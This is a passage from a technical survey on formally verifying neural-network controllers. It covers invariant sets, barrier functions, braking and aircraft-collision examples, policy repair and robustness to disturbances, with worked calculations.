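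The nine-variable benchmark is easy for another reason. Its first variable starts at −0.3 or above and grows by about 1 per unit of time, and in every unsafe state that variable is between −0.2 and −0.15. The system therefore can't reach an unsafe state after about 0.15 time units, so a short reachability calculation could check safety over that period.

Larger networks were harder to train. On the four-variable Peruffo system, the researchers tried four ways of splitting the surface, with ten runs each. The linear function succeeded in all 40 runs, and a network with two hidden layers succeeded in 15. On the Exponential system, the linear function never succeeded, and the two-layer network's success rate ranged from 0% to 90% depending on how the surface was split. The perfect score in the main comparison comes from settings chosen separately for each benchmark.

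### A safe action or a safe policy

Two of the benchmarks of Vertovec and colleagues leave the action u open. The condition then asks only that some admissible u satisfy

∇B(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≤ −αB(x),

where f(x) is now the plant's velocity without control, and g(x) describes the effect of the action. A function that meets this condition is a control barrier function, and {B ≤ 0} is a controlled invariant set. The proof shows that a safe action exists at every state in the set, but not that a given policy takes it.

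One of the two benchmarks makes the difference clear:

dx₁/dt = −x₁x₂ + u₁, dx₂/dt = −x₂² + u₂,

with each action between −0.5 and 0.5 and an obstacle of radius 0.3 around (1.5, 0). From (2.5, 0.1), a policy that always outputs zero lets the state drift in a straight line towards the origin, and it hits the obstacle after about four time units. Setting both actions to 0.5 lifts the state over the obstacle and brings it to rest near (0.71, 0.71). A control barrier function may therefore include the starting point, and the proof would be correct, but the idle policy would still crash.

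To certify the policy itself, the verifier must replace u with π(x). This condition is harder to meet, because B must not rise too fast under the action the policy takes, even if a better action is available. The bounds of Vertovec and colleagues allow f and g to be networks, so they could in principle cover a neural policy too, but none of the six benchmarks includes a neural policy.

Zhao and colleagues train the policy together with the barrier function that certifies it. One of their examples is a car that follows a straight line at speed 1. Its state is its distance d from the line and its angle θ to the line, with dd/dt = sin θ and dθ/dt = −u. The car starts within 1 of the line and within 11.25 degrees of the line's direction, and it must stay within 5 and 90 degrees, respectively. The policy has five hidden neurons and the barrier function has ten. Both learn from a grid of 65,536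 states, and an SMT solver then checks the strict boundary condition with the policy's action in the formula.

Training the policy and the barrier function together lets the policy adapt to what the barrier function can prove. But the basic loss rewards only safety, and Zhao and colleagues found that the resulting policies could be poor in other respects, such as stability. They therefore added a stability term to the loss, required a larger safety margin and limited the control inputs.

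## A controller that cannot be changed: finding the right shape of invariant

Only someone who may change the policy can train it together with its certificate. An authority that certifies a vendor's controller has to take the network as it is, so it can adapt only the candidate invariant. The system may still be safe if a candidate fails, so the authority has to keep looking for a set with the right shape that a verifier can still check.

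### A stable system with no invariant box

The closed loop from the first section that turns the plane by 45 degrees and shrinks it by a tenth is

x₁' = 0.636(x₁ − x₂), x₂' = 0.636(x₁ + x₂),

where 0.636 is 0.9 times the cosine of 45 degrees. Take any box with half-widths a and b. Across the box, x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂ each vary by up to a + b on either side of their middle values. The image of the box therefore has a half-width of 0.636(a + b) in both directions. To fit inside the box, this must be at most a and also at most b. Adding the two requirements gives 1.27(a + b) ≤ a + b, which is impossible. Moving the box elsewhere does not help, because the argument compares only widths.

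The regular octagon given by

|x₁| ≤ 1, |x₂| ≤ 1, |x₁ + x₂| ≤ √2, |x₁ − x₂| ≤ √2

is invariant, however, so an authority that tried only boxes would miss a proof that exists.

### Moving the faces of a box

Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2023), in *Forward Invariance in Neural Network Controlled Systems*, test whether boxes are invariant in continuous time. By Nagumo's condition, a box is invariant if no variable is decreasing on the face where it is at its lower limit or increasing on the face where it is at its upper limit. A box in n variables has 2n faces, so the test needs 2n guaranteed bounds, each on one variable's rate of change over one face. The method computes them by combining linear bounds on the network with bounds on the plant's derivatives, so the bounds retain much of the policy's stabilising effect.

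The same rates can be used to search for other invariant boxes, by moving each limit of the box at the rate just computed for its face. If the first box passes the test, its lower limits never fall and its upper limits never rise, so the box can only shrink or stay the same. A smaller box has tighter bounds, and Harapanahalli and colleagues prove that every box along the way is also invariant. For example, if dx/dt = −x + w, where the disturbance w is at most 0.1 in size, the interval [−1, 1] passes and its upper limit starts to fall at a rate of 0.9. The intervals shrink towards [−0.1, 0.1], and every trajectory from the first interval approaches that one. Running the motion backwards enlarges the box for as long as the test still passes.

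Song and colleagues call this method a test, not a search, because it does not specify what to try after a candidate fails. The first box does have to come from elsewhere, but once one box has passed, the method finds others, including larger ones.

For mechanical systems, the sides of the box must not follow position and velocity. Harapanahalli and Coogan (2026), in *Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs*, explain why with an object whose position is x₁ and whose velocity is x₂:

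dx₁/dt = x₂, dx₂/dt = u.

No policy can make a box of position and velocity limits invariant. At the corner where both are at their upper limits, the object is moving outward, and no force can stop it instantly.

Other coordinates can solve this problem. With the policy u = −2x₁ − 3x₂, the combinations z₁ = 2x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ + x₂ obey

dz₁/dt = −z₁, dz₂/dt = −2z₂.

Each coordinate shrinks independently of the other, so the box where both lie between −½ and ½ is invariant. Plotted in position and velocity, this box is a slanted parallelogram. For a neural policy, one can linearise the closed loop at its equilibrium and choose coordinates that separate the motion there in the same way.

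Harapanahalli and colleagues applied this to two vehicles in the plane, with eight state variables between them. A network with two layers of 100 neurons steered the leading vehicle, and the other followed it under a simple control law. The first slanted box took 0.38 seconds to verify, and a family of 93 nested ones took 40 seconds. The network had learned to avoid four obstacles on its way to the origin, but within the first box the leading vehicle is always within 0.06 of its resting point and more than three units from the nearest obstacle. The proof therefore shows that the vehicles stay near their goal, but not that they reach it without a collision.

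Slanting the box does not help the system that turns by 45 degrees. If some parallelogram were invariant, we could choose coordinates in which it is a square with sides of length 2. The step in these coordinates is a matrix with rows (p, q) and (r, s), and the image fits only if |p| + |q| ≤ 1 and |r| + |s| ≤ 1. A linear change of coordinates preserves the sum p + s = 1.27 and the determinant ps − qr = 0.81. With that sum, ps is at most 0.405 and |qr| is at most (1 − p)(1 − s), which is at most 0.132. The determinant would then be at most 0.54 rather than 0.81, so no parallelogram is invariant and the set needs more sides.

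### Polytopes as slices of larger boxes

A polytope with many sides becomes a box if one describes the state with more numbers than it needs. For the octagon, use four:

y = (x₁, x₂, (x₁ + x₂)/√2, (x₂ − x₁)/√2).

The octagon consists of the states for which all four lie between −1 and 1. In these numbers, the step is

y' = 0.9 · (−y₄, y₃, y₁, y₂).

The update reorders the four numbers, changes one sign and shrinks everything by a tenth, so the four-dimensional box with limits ±1 is invariant. In a real state, two of the numbers determine the other two, so most points in the box don't correspond to any real state. The points that do form a flat slice of the box, which is the octagon.

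Harapanahalli and Coogan turn this idea into a general test for continuous-time systems with neural policies. They write the polytope as the states x for which every entry of Hx lies between given limits. The matrix H has m rows, one for each pair of parallel sides. The lifted state is y = Hx, and it moves according to

dy/dt = H · f(H⁺y, π(H⁺y)).

Here H⁺ is a matrix that recovers the state from the lifted state, so H⁺H is the identity. The test then bounds the rates on the 2m faces of the lifted box. On each face, the method first uses the linear relations between the entries of y to discard values that no actual state can have.

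For example, suppose the policy for the object pushed by a force is still u = −2x₁ − 3x₂. Limiting each of x₁, x₂ and x₁ + x₂ to between −1 and 1 gives a hexagon.

- Where x₁ = 1, the limit on the sum forces x₂ ≤ 0, so the position cannot rise. The third limit cuts off the corner that ruined the box.
- Where x₂ = 1, x₁ lies between −1 and 0, so the velocity changes at a rate of at most 2 − 3 = −1.
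- Where x₁ + x₂ = 1, the sum changes at the rate −2(x₁ + x₂) = −2.

The opposite sides follow by symmetry, so the hexagon is invariant. With the standard pseudoinverse as H⁺, the automatic test gives bounds of 0, −1 and −4/3 for these faces. The last bound is looser than the true −2 because the test recovers the state from a combination of all three numbers and bounds each number separately.

Another valid H⁺ recovers the state as x₁ = y₁ and x₂ = y₃ − y₁. It gives the exact −2 on the third face but loosens the bound on the second from −1 to 0. The choice of H⁺ doesn't affect the real system, but it can determine whether the test passes, so Harapanahalli and Coogan let an optimiser choose it.

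The 2m limits form a single point in a 2m-dimensional space, and the test requires only one evaluation of a formula at that point. It does not sample along the boundary or split it into pieces. But it may reject a polytope that is invariant, because one set of bounds has to cover each face.

When the policy may change after all, the test also serves as a training loss:

L = Σ ReLU(upper rateᵢ + ε) + Σ ReLU(ε − lower rateᵢ).

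The upper rates are the bounds on the faces with upper limits, the lower rates are the bounds on the opposite faces, and ε is a small margin. Training adjusts the policy and H⁺ together while the polytope stays fixed. It stops as soon as the signs are right, at which point the proof is complete. If the vendor's policy is frozen, training can adjust only H⁺.

For a segway with three state variables and 2% uncertainty in each of 11 physical parameters, setup and training took 150 seconds. An earlier method, FI-ODE, took 2,758 seconds but certified a set with about 100 times the volume. Harapanahalli and Coogan suspect that FI-ODE's set is larger because FI-ODE can shape it during training, whereas their polytope cannot change.

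Their largest example is a platoon of 28 vehicles with 56 state variables, compared with eight for the lidar quadrotor. Setup took 8 minutes and training took 17. The lifted box has 168 faces, a count that grows linearly with the number of vehicles, whereas a grid over the states would grow exponentially. But the plant is much simpler than a quadrotor. Each vehicle is an object pushed by a force, with its acceleration uncertain by 10%, and all vehicles share one small network.

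The researchers also chose a helpful shape. For the vehicles with the tightest limits, position and velocity may each reach 0.1, but their sum may not exceed 0.08. A vehicle at the upper position limit is therefore already moving back at 0.02 or faster, whatever the network does.

### Bending the coordinates with an invertible network

Straight sides may suit a strongly nonlinear system poorly, and someone has to choose their directions. Song and colleagues instead let a second network learn curved coordinates while the policy stays fixed. This network computes a map T from states to new coordinates z = T(x), and it has an exact inverse T⁻¹. In Real NVP, the design they cite, each layer leaves some coordinates unchanged and uses them to scale and shift the rest, for example

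z₁ = x₁, z₂ = x₂ · exp(s(x₁)) + t(x₁),

where s and t can be any networks. To undo the layer, one computes s and t from the unchanged z₁, subtracts the shift and divides by the scale.

For the turning system, a hand-made map to curved coordinates can make a square invariant, which no linear change of coordinates could do. Let r be the distance of a state from the origin and m the larger of |x₁| and |x₂|. The map T(x) = (r/m)x, with T(0) = 0, stretches the unit disc into the square with sides at ±1, because the coordinate of T(x) that is larger in size has absolute value r. Each step multiplies r by 0.9, so the square is invariant in the new coordinates.

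In the new coordinates, the closed loop F becomes

G(z) = T(F(T⁻¹(z))).

Let J be the fixed box in these coordinates, a cube with limits ±1, and let I be its preimage, the set of states x with T(x) in J. Suppose a verifier proves that G maps J into J. Take any x in I. Then z = T(x) is in J, so G(z) is in J. Since T⁻¹(z) = x, we have G(z) = T(F(x)). Hence T(F(x)) is in J, so F(x) is in I, and I is invariant in the original coordinates.

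The proof holds for any invertible T, so poor training can prevent a proof but cannot make one wrong. The result is also a level set, {V ≤ 1}, where V(x) is the largest absolute value among the coordinates of T(x). An operator can check whether a starting state is covered just by computing V there. Like a barrier function, V may rise and fall as long as it stays at or below 1.

Invertibility also limits the possible shapes of I. Since T and its inverse are continuous, I is a deformed box, in one piece and without holes, so it cannot be a ring around an obstacle. If the closed loop is continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem implies that I contains an equilibrium.

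### Training the map

The user first states a preferred centre μ and preferred half-widths for the invariant, which set the map's initial scale. Training then samples points in the cube, follows each for three steps, and penalises the square of the largest amount by which any coordinate exceeds 0.995. This loss is slightly stricter than the condition the verifier checks, because the proof requires only one step and a limit of 1.

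The samples come from four sources: the interior of the cube, its boundary, a gradient search for the worst violations, and a store of boundary points that caused trouble earlier. The last group has the largest weight, more than seven times that of the interior points. For each group, the loss averages the penalty over the worst quarter of the points and adds a small multiple of the average penalty over the whole group. Another term pulls the centre of the set, T⁻¹(0), towards μ.

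After several consecutive rounds without a violation, the method runs a stronger gradient search for one. If the search finds none, training stops and α,β-CROWN checks the cube once. If that check does not succeed, the method returns failure and does not feed the verifier's findings back into training.

Nothing in the loss favours a larger I. The cube is fixed, but T can stretch a tiny neighbourhood of a stable equilibrium to fill it. The size of I therefore depends largely on the starting scale and on how far training has to move from it.

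### Results for 45 controllers

Song and colleagues trained 45 policies with a standard reinforcement learning library and then froze them. The pendulum and cart-pole come from Gymnasium, a widely used collection of simulated control tasks, and the take-off and landing drone comes from the code of Yang and colleagues. The method found a proven invariant for every policy. The table gives the volumes of these invariants, estimated by random sampling, and the volume of the preferred box.

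| System | State variables | Neurons in policy | Policies | Smallest set | Median set | Largest set | Preferred box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 128 | 20 | 0.929 | 1.307 | 1.308 | 1.8 |
| Cart and pole | 4 | 128 | 20 | 0.033 | 0.346 | 1.348 | 0.896 |
| Take-off and landing drone | 6 | 24 | 5 | 0.008 | 0.012 | 0.013 | 51.2 |

The pendulum may have been an easy test. At least half of the 20 sets span the same range of angular velocities to three decimal places, which suggests that the map needed little or no training for those policies. For the cart and pole, the largest set has 40 times the volume of the smallest, although the plant is the same. An authority could not simply rank the policies by these volumes, because the method doesn't try to make the sets large.

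The drone's sets are thin and slanted. They span roughly the preferred range in three of the six variables, but the median set fills only about 0.3% of the smallest axis-aligned box around it, so the drone can start far from its target only with the right combination of position, speed and tilt. Certified training, which could adjust the policy, gave a drone of this type a region with a volume of 47. That is about 4,000 times the volume, equivalent to four times the width in each dimension.

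### A baseline designed for another task

The baseline in these tests found no invariant for any of the 45 policies. Song and colleagues built it from the method of Yang and colleagues, which trains a policy and a Lyapunov function together, but kept the policy fixed. They do not explain why the modified method failed, but its conditions make failure likely.

V can fall as Yang and colleagues require only if the goal is an exact equilibrium. Their policy guarantees this by construction, but *Learning Maximal Lyapunov Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Controllers* (2026) notes that an ordinarily trained policy does not.

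Suppose a policy for the plant x' = 1.5x + u outputs u = −x + 0.01 for x between −1 and 1. The closed loop is x' = 0.5x + 0.01, which settles at 0.02 instead of 0. The interval [−1, 1] maps into [−0.49, 0.51], so it is invariant with a wide margin. But any V that is zero at 0 and positive elsewhere increases on the step from 0 to 0.01. Dropping the requirement that V decrease in a small neighbourhood of 0 helps only if that neighbourhood also contains 0.02, because V cannot decrease at an equilibrium.

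If the frozen policies had such offsets, no amount of training could have made the baseline succeed. A fairer baseline would first locate each policy's equilibrium and centre V there. It would also not require convergence, which Song and colleagues do not have to prove. The baseline's result of zero out of 45 is therefore weak evidence of how hard it is to find invariants for fixed policies.

The running times are equally hard to interpret. The new method was faster on the 40 pendulum and cart-and-pole policies and slower on the five drones, where the baseline failed quickly.

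Song and colleagues know of no other work on exactly their problem, but some methods are closely related. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) mentions an earlier method that uses semidefinite programming to find the largest possible invariant set for an already trained policy. *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (2025) certifies the stability of fixed policies. In its extension to joint training, the Lyapunov function may rise temporarily before it falls, and the resulting set is no longer guaranteed to be invariant. *Learning Maximal Lyapunov Functions* estimates the region of attraction of a fixed policy and can recompute it after an actuator fault without retraining the policy. These methods would make more informative comparisons.

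### Between control steps, and outside the safe set

The proof covers only the states at the control steps. To cover the time between steps, Song and colleagues propose to bound how far the state can move during one control period, enlarge I by that amount, and check that the enlarged set contains no unsafe state. They do not compute this bound in their experiments, and they suggest that it can be left out in practice if the period is short enough. With Gymnasium's standard step of 0.05 seconds, a pendulum turning at 1.5 radians per second moves about 4 degrees between updates. The median set extends about 24 degrees to either side of upright, so the enlargement would matter if the angle limit were close to the edge of the set.

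Enlarging the set also does not correct errors in the plant model at the control steps. Gymnasium moves the pendulum and the cart with variants of Euler's method, which are inexact, as the pendulum section showed. A real system could therefore end a step slightly outside I, and the proof does not cover what happens next. The 0.995 in the training loss does not guarantee a margin, because the verifier checks only that the next state lies within the limits of ±1.

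The experiments also specify no unsafe states and no required starting states. They therefore show that the 45 sets meet the second of the three conditions for a safety proof, closure under the step, but do not test the other two. Song and colleagues suggest that if the safe set is a box, the user can enter its centre and half-widths as the preferred ones. But these are only preferences, and all 45 sets extend beyond their preferred boxes in at least one variable. At least half of the cart-and-pole sets include tilts of about 18 degrees, although Gymnasium counts the pole as fallen once it tilts by more than 12 degrees.

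An authority could check the two missing conditions with the same verifier. If the starting states form a box, the verifier has to show that T maps them into the cube. If the safe states form a box, it has to show that T⁻¹ maps the cube into a smaller version of that box, shrunk to allow for movement between steps. Neither check involves the policy or the plant. To make the second check likely to pass, the training loss would also need to penalize points of the cube that T⁻¹ sends outside the safe set.

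## Collision avoidance and braking: starting from an invariant that is already known

For some tasks, physics or an earlier proof already supplies an invariant. A car approaching a wall is safe as long as it can still stop in time. The states from which it can stop form a controlled invariant set, meaning that in each of these states some action keeps the system in the set. The remaining problem is to ensure that the network takes such an action in every state of the set.

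### Braking before a wall

A car drives towards a wall at x = 10. Its position x and speed v follow

x' = x + v, v' = v + u,

where the action u lies between −1 and 1, and every state with x above 10 is unsafe. If the car brakes fully from a whole-number speed v ≥ 0, it moves v units, then v − 1, and so on down to 1. These distances add up to v(v + 1)/2, so the car can avoid the wall exactly when

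x + v(v + 1)/2 ≤ 10.

At speed 3, the car needs 6 units to stop under full braking. From position 4, it moves to 7, then 9, and stops at 10. From position 5, it moves to 8, then 10, then 11, so a crash is already certain when the car is five units from the wall.

At position 4 and speed 3, every safe policy must output exactly −1. The next position is 7 whatever the policy does, which leaves 3 units. Full braking reduces the speed to 2, and stopping from there takes exactly 3 units. If the policy outputs −1 + δ instead, the speed is 2 + δ, and even with full braking from then on the car travels

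(2 + δ) + (1 + δ) + δ = 3 + 3δ.

An output of −0.99 therefore puts the car 0.03 past the wall. A network would rarely output exactly −1, but if the actuator clips commands to [−1, 1], any raw output of −1 or less becomes exactly −1.

The same reasoning gives a limit for every state. From any speed v, the stopping distance is

D(v) = ReLU(v) + ReLU(v − 1) + ReLU(v − 2) + …,

and an action u keeps the car in the set if x + v + D(v + u) ≤ 10. At speed 3 this allows the following actions:

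| Position | Actions that keep the car safe |
|---|---|
| 4 | −1 only |
| 3 | −1 to −2/3 |
| 2 | −1 to −1/3 |
| 1 | −1 to 0 |
| 0 | −1 to 1/4 |
| −3 or less | all |

These limits relate the network's output to the state, as the bridge in the maze does, but they follow from the invariant and apply to any network. They are tightest at the edge of the set, so a network is most likely to violate them there.

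### Invariants from a theorem prover

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) takes the invariant and the permitted actions from a formal proof for systems that move continuously between control decisions. Differential dynamic logic can describe differential equations and discrete decisions together. Its theorem prover, KeYmaera X, can show that a system stays in an invariant forever as long as its controller chooses only permitted actions.

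Their running example is a car that follows another car driving at constant speed. Let d be the gap between them, w the speed at which the gap closes, and B the strongest braking. The invariant is

d > 0 and w² ≤ 2Bd.

Under full braking, d changes at the rate −w and w at the rate −B. The quantity 2Bd − w² then changes at the rate −2Bw + 2Bw = 0, so full braking never takes the car out of the set and is always permitted. Holding the current speed is permitted if the car could still stop after one more control period T:

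2B(d − Tw) > w².

Other accelerations must meet a similar condition. A further clause rules out a collision in the middle of a period, so the proof covers every instant, not only the moments when the controller acts.

A program turns the proven rule into a formula that decides whether an action is permitted in a given state. The network is safe for unlimited time if no state satisfies

"the state is in the invariant, and the network's action there is not permitted".

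This question concerns only the network, but ordinary network verifiers cannot handle it. They accept only linear conditions in a simple arrangement, and this formula contains squares and many nested alternatives. Teuber and colleagues enclose each curve between straight lines and divide the inputs into pieces, with one linear query for each piece. A violation that the verifier reports may result only from this approximation, so an SMT solver checks the original formula near the reported state, using the single linear function that a ReLU network computes there. The method therefore reports a violation exactly when one exists.

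For a cruise-control network with four layers of 64 neurons, the tool found unsafe actions at about 3% of the inputs. One such input was near a gap of 5 and a closing speed of 25, with B = 100 and T = 0.1. The car needs 25²/200 = 3.125 units to stop, so it is still in the invariant. If it holds its speed for one period, the gap shrinks to 2.5 and a crash becomes certain. To stay in the invariant, it has to brake with more than about 22% of full force. The network didn't brake that hard, and the simulated car crashed.

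The researchers then trained the network further, starting about 13% of the runs in the regions where it had failed. After two rounds it passed everywhere except at gaps below 0.08, where an emergency brake would have to take over. The check took about two minutes. It covers gaps up to 100 and relative speeds up to 200, and the guarantee ends if the car leaves those ranges.

Other tools did much worse on this network. NNV, the reachability tool from the maze tests, took 711 seconds to prove that the system stays safe for a tenth of a second when starting from 0.009% of the states. Three other reachability tools returned no answer. None of six general-purpose solvers could decide the formula when given it together with the whole network.

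The group also tried to prove with NNV that no trajectory leaves the invariant. NNV needs sets with straight sides, so they gave it an approximation of the invariant that left out states near the curved edge. With one choice of settings, NNV "verified" even the network that causes crashes, because many of that network's unsafe actions occur in the states left out.

### Aircraft collision advisories

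The main test concerns networks that advise pilots how to avoid near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The nine possible advisories range from "clear of conflict" to "climb at 2,500 feet per minute or more". A separate network with 270 ReLUs takes over after each advisory. The invariant and the permitted advisories come from a proof that Jeannin and colleagues had already published for this kind of system.

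Teuber and colleagues examined every encounter in which the other aircraft flies level, is at most 8,000 feet above or below, and is between 6 and 40 seconds away. They left out "clear of conflict", as the earlier proof had.

| Previous advisory | Result | Regions with violations | Total time | First violation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | – | 0.35 h | – |
| Do not descend | safe | – | 0.28 h | – |
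| Descend at 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 49,428 | 5.45 h | 2 min |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 34,658 | 5.18 h | 5 min |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5,360 | 4.05 h | 58 min |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 11,323 | 4.89 h | 22 min |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5,259 | 3.66 h | 83 min |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 7,846 | 4.45 h | 32 min |

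An action that a proven rule forbids may not lead to a crash, because the rule may be stricter than necessary. The researchers therefore worked out, for each of the six unsafe networks, an encounter in which following the network's advice ends in a near collision. In one, the pilot is already climbing at 1,500 feet per minute when the network advises a descent at the same rate, and the near collision follows six seconds later. In another, the network repeats its previous advisory. All these encounters start inside the invariant, so a permitted advisory would have prevented the near collisions.

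The two positive results apply only when the other aircraft flies level. When it climbs or descends, a partial search found near collisions for both networks too. Even in level encounters, one of the two networks may issue an advisory after which an unsafe network takes over, so there is no safety proof for the system as a whole.

The exact check was necessary for the "do not climb" network because the straight-line approximations alone produced false violations. The way the tool divided the inputs also reduced the number of queries. For one network, it needed about 19,000, whereas naively expanding the formula could have produced 39 trillion.

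In a smaller test, a network learned to steer an airship around obstacles in gusty wind. The airship flew for 30,000 simulated steps without crashing, but the verifier found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the state space. The simulator chose gusts at random, so the sequences that lead to a crash rarely occurred.

### Computing the set when no formula exists

The braking distance has a simple formula because the plant is simple. Ye and colleagues, in work from August 2026, consider plants of the form

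x' = f₀(x, u) + N(x, u),

where f₀ is a known model and N is a network that has learned what the model misses. Nobody can write down the largest controlled invariant set of such a plant, so they compute one set that lies inside it and another that contains it.

For the inner set, the algorithm starts with all allowed states and repeatedly removes those from which no action leads back into the remaining set. In the braking example, the highest remaining position at speed 3 falls from 10 to 7, then 5, then 4, where it stays.

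A computer has to do this with boxes instead of single states. The algorithm keeps a box if it finds one action that, according to guaranteed bounds, takes every state in the box into the current set. Otherwise it halves the box, and it discards pieces that still fail at the smallest permitted size. When a whole pass removes nothing, every remaining box has an action that keeps its states in the set, so together the boxes form a controlled invariant set.

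Ye and colleagues need to test only finitely many of the infinitely many possible actions. For each box, they bound the next state by functions that are linear in the action u. Suppose the plant is x' = 1.5x + u, with actions between −1 and 1, the current set is [−2, 2] and the box is [1, 1.2]. The next state then lies between 1.5 + u and 1.8 + u. As u varies, this range can start or stop fitting in the set only when one of its ends crosses −2 or 2, which happens at u = 0.2 and u = 0.5. These values divide the actions into three intervals, and it is enough to test one action in each. The test at u = −0.4 succeeds because the next state is between 1.1 and 1.4. With two control inputs, the crossings are lines that divide the actions into polygons, and the algorithm tests one point in each.

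The outer set comes from the opposite calculation, which marks boxes as lost. A box is certainly lost if every action takes all its states out of the allowed region or into boxes already known to be lost. At speed 3, the algorithm first marks the positions above 7, then those above 5 and finally those above 4. Each mark is correct as soon as the algorithm makes it, so this calculation can stop at any time. The inner calculation has to run to the end, because before then its set can include states from which the car will crash. After two passes, for example, it still contains position 5 at speed 3.

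Boxes that neither calculation settles remain undecided, and together they cover less space as the smallest box shrinks. In a lane-keeping example where a network models the entire plant, computing the inner set took less than four seconds at 1,024 boxes per side. In the other example, an agent moves through a turbulent flow learned by a network with three layers of 256 neurons, and the time rose from 80 seconds at 1,024 boxes per side to 34 minutes at 4,096.

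Both examples have only two state variables, which keeps the number of boxes manageable. The sets are invariant only for the learned model. In the lane-keeping example, the network's mean squared error corresponds to a typical error of about 0.0007 per step, roughly half the width of the smallest box. A real car near the edge of the set could therefore leave it. Ye and colleagues defer extending the method to handle such uncertainty to later work.

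### A network that can output only permitted actions

For each box, the working actions form a union of polygons or their higher-dimensional equivalents, which can have separate parts. For example, a car heading straight for a post can swerve left or right, but steering between the two would hit the post. *ShardNet* (Chung and Kousik, 2026) presents a network architecture whose outputs always lie in a given union of this kind.

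It produces an action in three steps:

1. An ordinary network proposes an action.
2. A second network estimates how far the proposal is from each part of the permitted set and selects the part that seems closest. If the proposal is already permitted, it stays as it is.
3. A small optimisation problem finds the point of the selected part that is closest to the proposal, and this point is the output.

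In the braking example at position 3 and speed 3, a proposal of 0.2 becomes −2/3. At position 4 every proposal becomes −1.

The output is always permitted, whatever the two networks' weights, because step 2 never selects an empty part and step 3 always ends inside the selected part. A badly trained second network can only make the correction larger than necessary. Unlike a run-time guard's correction, this one is part of the network during training, so the first network learns to perform well with it in place.

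The guarantee requires a permitted action for every state in the given set, so the set must be controlled invariant. The plant must also be piecewise linear, so that the permitted state-action pairs form a union of polyhedra. Fixing the current state then gives a union of polyhedra for the action alone.

Chung and Kousik tested the design on double integrators, which have a position, a velocity and a force, like the car in front of the wall. In the first test, a network with three hidden neurons had to imitate the policy u = −2x₁ − x₂ while keeping the system inside a region made of two polyhedra.

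| Method | Mean squared difference from the target policy | Stays in the region |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.000008 | no |
| Training with repair of violations | 0.8 | yes |
| ShardNet | 0.3 | yes, even before training |

A controller trained in the ordinary way matches the target almost perfectly but still leaves the region, so no safe policy can match the target everywhere. Part of the remaining 0.3 is therefore due to the safety requirement rather than a failure of training.

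In the other tests, the invariant itself came from a learned ReLU network Q(x, u), where Q ≤ 0 means that action u is permitted in state x. Such a function is valid if every state with a permitted action satisfies the safety requirement and every permitted action leads to a state that also has a permitted action.

An earlier method retrained Q whenever loose bounds suggested a violation, which often shrank the set unnecessarily. Chung and Kousik first check each suspected violation exactly and retrain Q only if it is real. Their method produced a set three times as large and took 113 rounds of correction instead of 444. However, the final check for all states rules out only violations of at least ε, a small positive constant, so the next state might have no action with Q ≤ 0, only one with Q slightly above zero.

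They then trained ShardNet policies on three such functions and simulated 3,000 starts for ten steps each. With the two verified functions, no run left the set or broke a safety limit. With the third, unverified function, 0.667% of the runs broke a limit, and 0.167% reached a state with no permitted action, where a backup policy would have to take over.

The learned functions divided the permitted set into 5,325 to 13,251 parts, even though the system has only two state variables. Solving an optimisation problem for each action also makes the network slower to run.

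### Repairing a policy that fails verification

When verification fails, the action that needs changing may come several steps before the crash. Suppose the car approaching the wall starts at position 4 with speed 3 and its policy never brakes. It moves to 7, 10 and then 13. At position 10, no action can prevent the crash. Full braking from position 7 is also too late, because the car still moves to 10 and then 12. The car has to start braking at position 4, so a repair program given only the wall's position has to go back to that step. A program given the invariant finds the mistake at once, because the first move takes the car to position 7 at speed 3, which is outside the invariant set.

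Kresse and colleagues, whose November 2026 method also repaired the docking policies, measured how much time knowing the lost states in advance saves. They used the same cruise-control task as Teuber and colleagues, where the braking formula gives the exact set of lost states. For gaps up to 30, verification and repair took 3 seconds on average with the exact set and 163 seconds without it. When the program recorded lost states as it discovered them, the time fell to 29 seconds.

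For gaps up to 100, the program sometimes had to plan more than ten steps ahead if it was not given the set. This was feasible only when full braking was the sole alternative. The program then took 19 seconds instead of 2 and changed 12.6% of the policy instead of 8.2%.

Repairs can conflict, because the policy applies the same action throughout a cell and two failures may require different actions there. A solver therefore looks for one choice of actions that satisfies all the repairs found so far, preferably close to the original policy. If none exists, the program goes further back in time. The program always finishes but may return "unknown".

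The guarantee for a successful repair holds for unlimited time if the reachable set at some step falls inside the previous one, which gives an inductive invariant. If this does not happen within a chosen number of steps T, the guarantee covers only those T steps.

All five cruise-control policies reached such an invariant within 200 steps, so their guarantee has no time limit. It covers about 96% of the recoverable starting states in which the gap is closing. Their average reward also rose, from 2,434 to 3,861. For comparison, Kresse and colleagues retrained the original policies with a method that is given only the unsafe states, and none of the retrained policies was safe even in simulation.

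In tasks with a goal, such as docking, the guarantee ends when the system arrives. In another such task, a car must pass two obstacles to reach its goal. Its original policy had no accidents in 1,000 simulated runs, but verification failed at the third step. The program changed the steering in 39 cells within 42 seconds, and the policy then passed verification. The simulated runs hardly ever entered some of those cells, so the failure may have come from either a rare danger or loose bounds.

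## Unknown dynamics, disturbances and imperfect sensing

Every proof so far depends on a model of the plant, and most treat that model as exact. In practice, wind gusts disturb real plants, sensors measure the state with error, and some plants have no known equations. A proof of invariance then needs another assumption in place of the exact model, and it matters whether anyone can check it.

### Disturbances with a known limit

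Suppose the next state also depends on a disturbance w, which may take any value in a known set W. The closure condition then requires the next state to lie in I for every state x in I and every w in W. Serry, Fitzsimmons and Liu (2026), in *Safe and Robust Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Systems*, call a set with this property a robust invariant set.

Take the plant x' = 1.5x + u + w, with |w| ≤ δ and the policy that never pushes harder than 1. The interval [−2, 2] has no margin, so it fails for every positive δ. For an interval [−c, c] with c of at least 1, the largest possible next state is 1.5c − 1 + δ, which is at most c if c ≤ 2 − 2δ. For c below 1 it is 0.5c + δ, which requires c ≥ 2δ. The interval is therefore invariant exactly when

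2δ ≤ c ≤ 2 − 2δ.

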